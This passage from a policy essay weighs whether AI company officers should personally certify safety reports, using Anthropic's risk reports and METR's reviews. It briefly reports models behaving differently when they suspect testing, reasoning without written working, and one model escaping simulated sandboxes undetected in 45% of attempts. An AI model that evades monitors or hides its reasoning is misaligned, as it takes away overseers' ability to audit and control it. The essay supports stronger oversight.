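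A signatory could usefully refuse to sign until her staff have estimated how much the model's suspicion that it is being tested changes the results, and have put the estimate in the report even if its range is embarrassingly wide. She still wouldn't know how the model would act when certain that nobody is watching, because nobody knows that.

She would have to repeat the exercise for each model, because the evidence goes out of date. Investigators often rely on the reasoning a model writes down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong maths competitor about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing out its working. The best earlier model could only manage problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in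 AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Judging whether the sentence is true

An engineer certifying aircraft software or the electronics in a car can use an industry standard that sets how much checking each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, note that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself how much checking is enough. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks either. If Hallam certifies that her model's risk is "acceptable", a court has no standard for judging whether it is.

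Giving her a number wouldn't be enough. A safety case can put the risk very low and still leave the reader wondering how far to trust it. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small fragment of a case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in every part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

With 95% confidence in each of seven parts, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%, and a full safety case has many more parts.

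The remaining doubt can also swamp the number. Say Hallam is 95% confident in an argument that her model has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the argument is wrong, she thinks that the chance might be one in a thousand. Her overall estimate should then be roughly

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000,

which is 500 times the figure in the safety case. To keep the doubt from adding more than one in ten million, she would need 99.99% confidence in the argument, and it is hard to think of anything about a new AI model that deserves that.

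Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate arguments for the same conclusion might help. Two independent arguments that each have a 20% chance of failing would both fail only 4% of the time. In practice the arguments often wouldn't be independent, because both may rely on tests that the model can recognise.

A supporter of certification can fall back on narrower statements, and METR's review of the February report shows how much the choice of statement matters. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It criticised the survey's small sample, the way Anthropic asked the questions and the miscounted answer. By METR's assessment, an officer who certified that the risk was very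 low would have been right, but she would have been wrong to certify that the report supported that conclusion. She would also have been wrong to certify that the report gave the survey answers correctly, and anyone with the answers could have proved that error in five minutes.

The third statement is the easiest to enforce but gives the least information about safety, and better drafting wouldn't remove that trade-off. Still, a law that held officers accountable for the provable statements would have improved the February report. A law covering "acceptable risk" would mostly have led to disputes between expert witnesses.

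### What a certificate would have changed in August

Anthropic's August report is a harder test, because the disputed sentence was arguably true. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The dispute was over whether AI had doubled the pace, which would cross the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much.

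Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. The company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which read both versions, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

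METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

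The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report before they approve it, so they presumably had the doubt in writing. But it would be unfair to treat the November estimate as something they were hiding in August. METR had records and interviews up to late October, including data on newer models that nobody had in July. Even then, its team wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up.

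A certificate might have changed the text, depending on how the certificate was worded. An officer could have certified that the report was accurate, because the central estimate was below two. She would have had more trouble certifying that the public version left out nothing that would make it misleading. "Not yet by a factor of 2" sounds as if the company had ruled two out, and her lawyer would have known about the sentence in the private version. The easiest way to protect her would have been to add "though we may already exceed it", which would have told readers in August something they otherwise learned in November.

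For this to work, she would have to certify the published version. If she certified only the complete one, she would be assuring the public about a document it couldn't read.

A certificate could also have required a forecast. Anthropic's threshold counts what the company *expects*, and the technology keeps improving, so an officer looking at an estimate of nearly two should have had to write down when she expected the company to pass the threshold. An answer such as "within months" or "not this year" would have been more informative than a denial that the company had passed it yet, and people could now compare that answer with what happened.

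It is not clear that any of this would have stopped the plans. METR thought the risk was low whether or not the models had crossed the threshold, so the officers could have signed the better statement and still approved the same plans.

### Refusing and stopping the decision

A chief executive can usually stop a launch, and Amodei's pause on new general releases in November is a recent example. A law could give the same power to any officer by forbidding release without her signature. But a refusal achieves little if someone else can sign instead, as happened with the Challenger launch.

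AI companies also have the problem that a model is often in use before anyone decides whether to certify it. Staff may have worked with it for weeks, and it may be helping to build its successor. If Hallam refuses to certify it for sale, it stays in use inside the company. Refusing to sign a periodic report has even less effect, since the report covers models that people are already using. The August report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and Anthropic had newer ones by the time METR reviewed the findings.

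The obvious reply is to attach the certificate to decisions instead of reports. Hallam would sign before most employees get access to a model, before customers do, and before the model does research with little supervision. Without her signature, the model would stay with the smaller group. She would not have to choose between full release and no release, which is the choice most likely to make her give in. If she refused at the first stage, 50 testers would still have the model but 5,000 colleagues would not, and her employer could survive that.

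Certification would be slow, which would be the biggest problem for a company that releases often. If the rules required a new certificate for every small update, officers would soon be signing them in batches. A developer would need to agree with its regulator in advance which changes require a new certificate.

### When false signing pays

Suppose that Hallam knows her model failed a required test. If she certifies anyway and the company launches on time, she personally gains $4 million in bonus and shares. If somebody catches and punishes her, the fine, the lost pay and the damage to her career cost her $10 million. For someone who cares only about the money, false signing pays when

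gain > chance of punishment × penalty.

| Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Expected result of signing falsely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million | $3.5 million gain |
| 10% | $1 million | $3 million gain |
| 40% | $4 million | Nothing either way |
| 60% | $6 million | $2 million loss |

If she also has to repay the $4 million when caught, the break-even chance of being caught falls from 40% to about 29%. Repayment is therefore worth including, but she would still expect to profit if the chance were 10%. Without repayment, the penalty would have to be $40 million to deter her at that chance.

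Most executives wouldn't lie about a failed safety test for $4 million, and many would give up far more than that to avoid a small chance of prison. The calculation matters because some would lie. It also suggests focusing on detection rather than harsher penalties. Legislators can't keep raising penalties without making prosecutors and juries reluctant to impose them, but a regulator can often raise the chance of detection quite cheaply by rerunning a few tests without warning.

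The chance of detecting a false statement about documents could now be fairly high when an outsider gets to see the originals. METR found the miscounted survey answer and the gap between the two versions of the August report. But the company still controls what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that the redactions mattered but not what was in them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal report alone, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. To its credit, Anthropic made no redactions to that review and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a company that had lied would presumably have used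 the veto.

False claims about a model's behaviour are harder to catch. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest of the UK institute's simulated sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning, and the model refused to try in 64% of all runs. Even so, if Hallam falsely certified that her monitoring would catch such an escape, the company's logs might contain no evidence that she was wrong. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before release and to investigate after an incident.

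*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check the claims. Certification badly needs those checks, because without them the chance in the table's left-hand column may be close to zero for the statements that matter most.

The sum doesn't account for an officer who is sincere but wrong. If Hallam believes the model passed, she doesn't think she is lying, so she doesn't expect a penalty, and making it ten times larger won't change her mind. The officers who approved Anthropic's February report would have been in this position over the missing filters.

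A duty of reasonable inquiry gives the penalty some hold on her. Say there is a 5% chance that the safety case has a serious flaw, and a 10% chance of a $10 million penalty if it does and she didn't look. Checking is then worth

0.05 × 0.10 × $10 million = $50,000

to her. She would give up an afternoon for that, and perhaps a weekend. She wouldn't willingly accept a month's delay that cost her half a million.

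No personal penalty can match the harm from a catastrophe. If an event kills 1,000 people and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $10 billion. If releasing the model carries a 1 in 100 chance of this, the expected loss to the public is $100 million. Hallam owns $50 million. Even if a court were certain to take all of it after the event, her expected loss would be only $500,000, an eighth of what she gains by launching. Prison would add to that, but only up to the rest of her life, and a bad enough disaster might leave no court to sentence her.

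It would be better to punish a false statement in a certification when someone discovers it than to wait until harm occurs. This applies even if nothing has gone wrong and the model is selling well. Prosecutors would find such a case less appealing, but bringing it might prevent harm.

### What certification could make worse

The most serious drawback of certification is probably that people would stop writing down their doubts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, began as a sceptic of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it didn't have to disclose. One of them was the 11 months without filters. If an officer had certified in February, on pain of a personal fine, that those safeguards were working, then in August she would have been approving a paragraph that proved her certificate false. She might well have approved it, but the engineer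 who found the gap would have had to think about whom he was getting into trouble, and the company's lawyers would have wanted to see his draft first.

A legislator can reduce this problem by protecting anyone who corrects a mistake promptly and in good faith. ARI has proposed such a protection for company filings. It shouldn't cover corrections made just before the press reports the mistake. The protection must also extend to engineers' notes, or engineers will raise their objections only in conversation. Prasoon Goyal's case at Davis-Besse would discourage them from putting objections in writing.

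Defensive paperwork is more likely than concealment and less harmful. Hallam's lawyers would add caveats until the 186 pages became 400, making the important doubt hard to find. Regulators could limit the damage by requiring a two-page list of unresolved problems, signed separately, with no appendices.

Certification could also lead to scapegoating. After an accident, the board, the investors and perhaps the government would benefit if one named person took the blame. The criticism of ten individuals after the Nimrod crash was more careful than most, but the ten still included a junior civilian who should never have been given the job. At an AI company, the risk depends on who signs. It would be unjust to ruin a head of testing over a launch that the chief executive insisted on, but a chief executive who made the decision and profited from it deserves less sympathy.

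A company can also get the signature it wants without bribery, by promoting an optimistic candidate over a more worried one, who may then leave. This would be hard to prove and might undo most of the benefits of certification. Requiring the board to approve the signatory's removal would help with dismissals but wouldn't prevent selective promotion. A public list of who held the post, and for how long, would help a little more, since five signatories in four years would be a warning.

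Last, the public might trust a certified model more than it deserves. Companies could advertise a model as "certified safe by the chief technology officer", and few customers would read the definition of "safe". Even careful ratings can falsely reassure people. Two of the four risk categories in Anthropic's August report had worsened, but neither was rated above "low", according to ai.rud.is. A simple remedy is to state on the certificate what it covers and to ban companies by law from using it in marketing.

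Whether the gains exceed these harms depends mostly on what the officer certifies. She could certify that the published report includes every required test result and every unresolved objection. A written doubt would then help make her certificate accurate, and this kind of certification could well do more good than harm at a large developer. If she instead certifies that the model is safe, which nobody knows how to check, each written doubt is evidence against her, and everyone below her has a reason to keep quiet.

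### Choosing the signatory

| | Chief executive | Safety officer | Outside verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the evidence | A summary, unless she asks for more | Detailed | Whatever the company provides |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | Only if the board or the law grants it | Only if a regulator acts on its findings |
| Main pressure to agree | Rivals and revenue | An employer who controls her career | The hope of being invited back |
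| What the signatory could honestly certify | That she read the objections and accepts the remaining risk | That the record is complete | What it examined, what it couldn't see, and whether it agrees |

The safety officer is the natural choice if the signer's knowledge matters most. But if she signs alone, she bears the liability for a launch that benefits the chief executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder, so he is presumably harder to pressure than an ordinary employee, but he is also more invested in the company's success. After METR's November assessment he wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Two or three frank sentences like that, signed and attached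 to the August report, would have been more useful than a certificate that the report was accurate.

An outside verifier has no bonus tied to the launch and can embarrass the company, but depends on it for evidence. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Any outside signatory would also have to rely on tests that are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automated research are getting harder to measure. There are also too few verifiers. ARI observes that no independent private market for this work exists yet, and wants the government to do it until one does.

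If the law allows only one signature, it should be the chief executive's, because she makes the decision and can pay for any checks she thinks she needs. Hallam, the chief technology officer, would be a reasonable second choice because she understands more of the evidence. But the chief executive can overrule her, and a certificate signed by someone whose objections were overruled is worse than no certificate.

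More than one person could sign, though. The safety officer could certify that the record is complete and attach her own objections, which nobody else may edit. The chief executive could then certify that she has read the objections, answer each in writing, and take responsibility for going ahead. The verifier could publish its opinion along with a list of what the company withheld. Each would be signing for something they know, and the chief executive couldn't later claim that nobody had told her about the objections.
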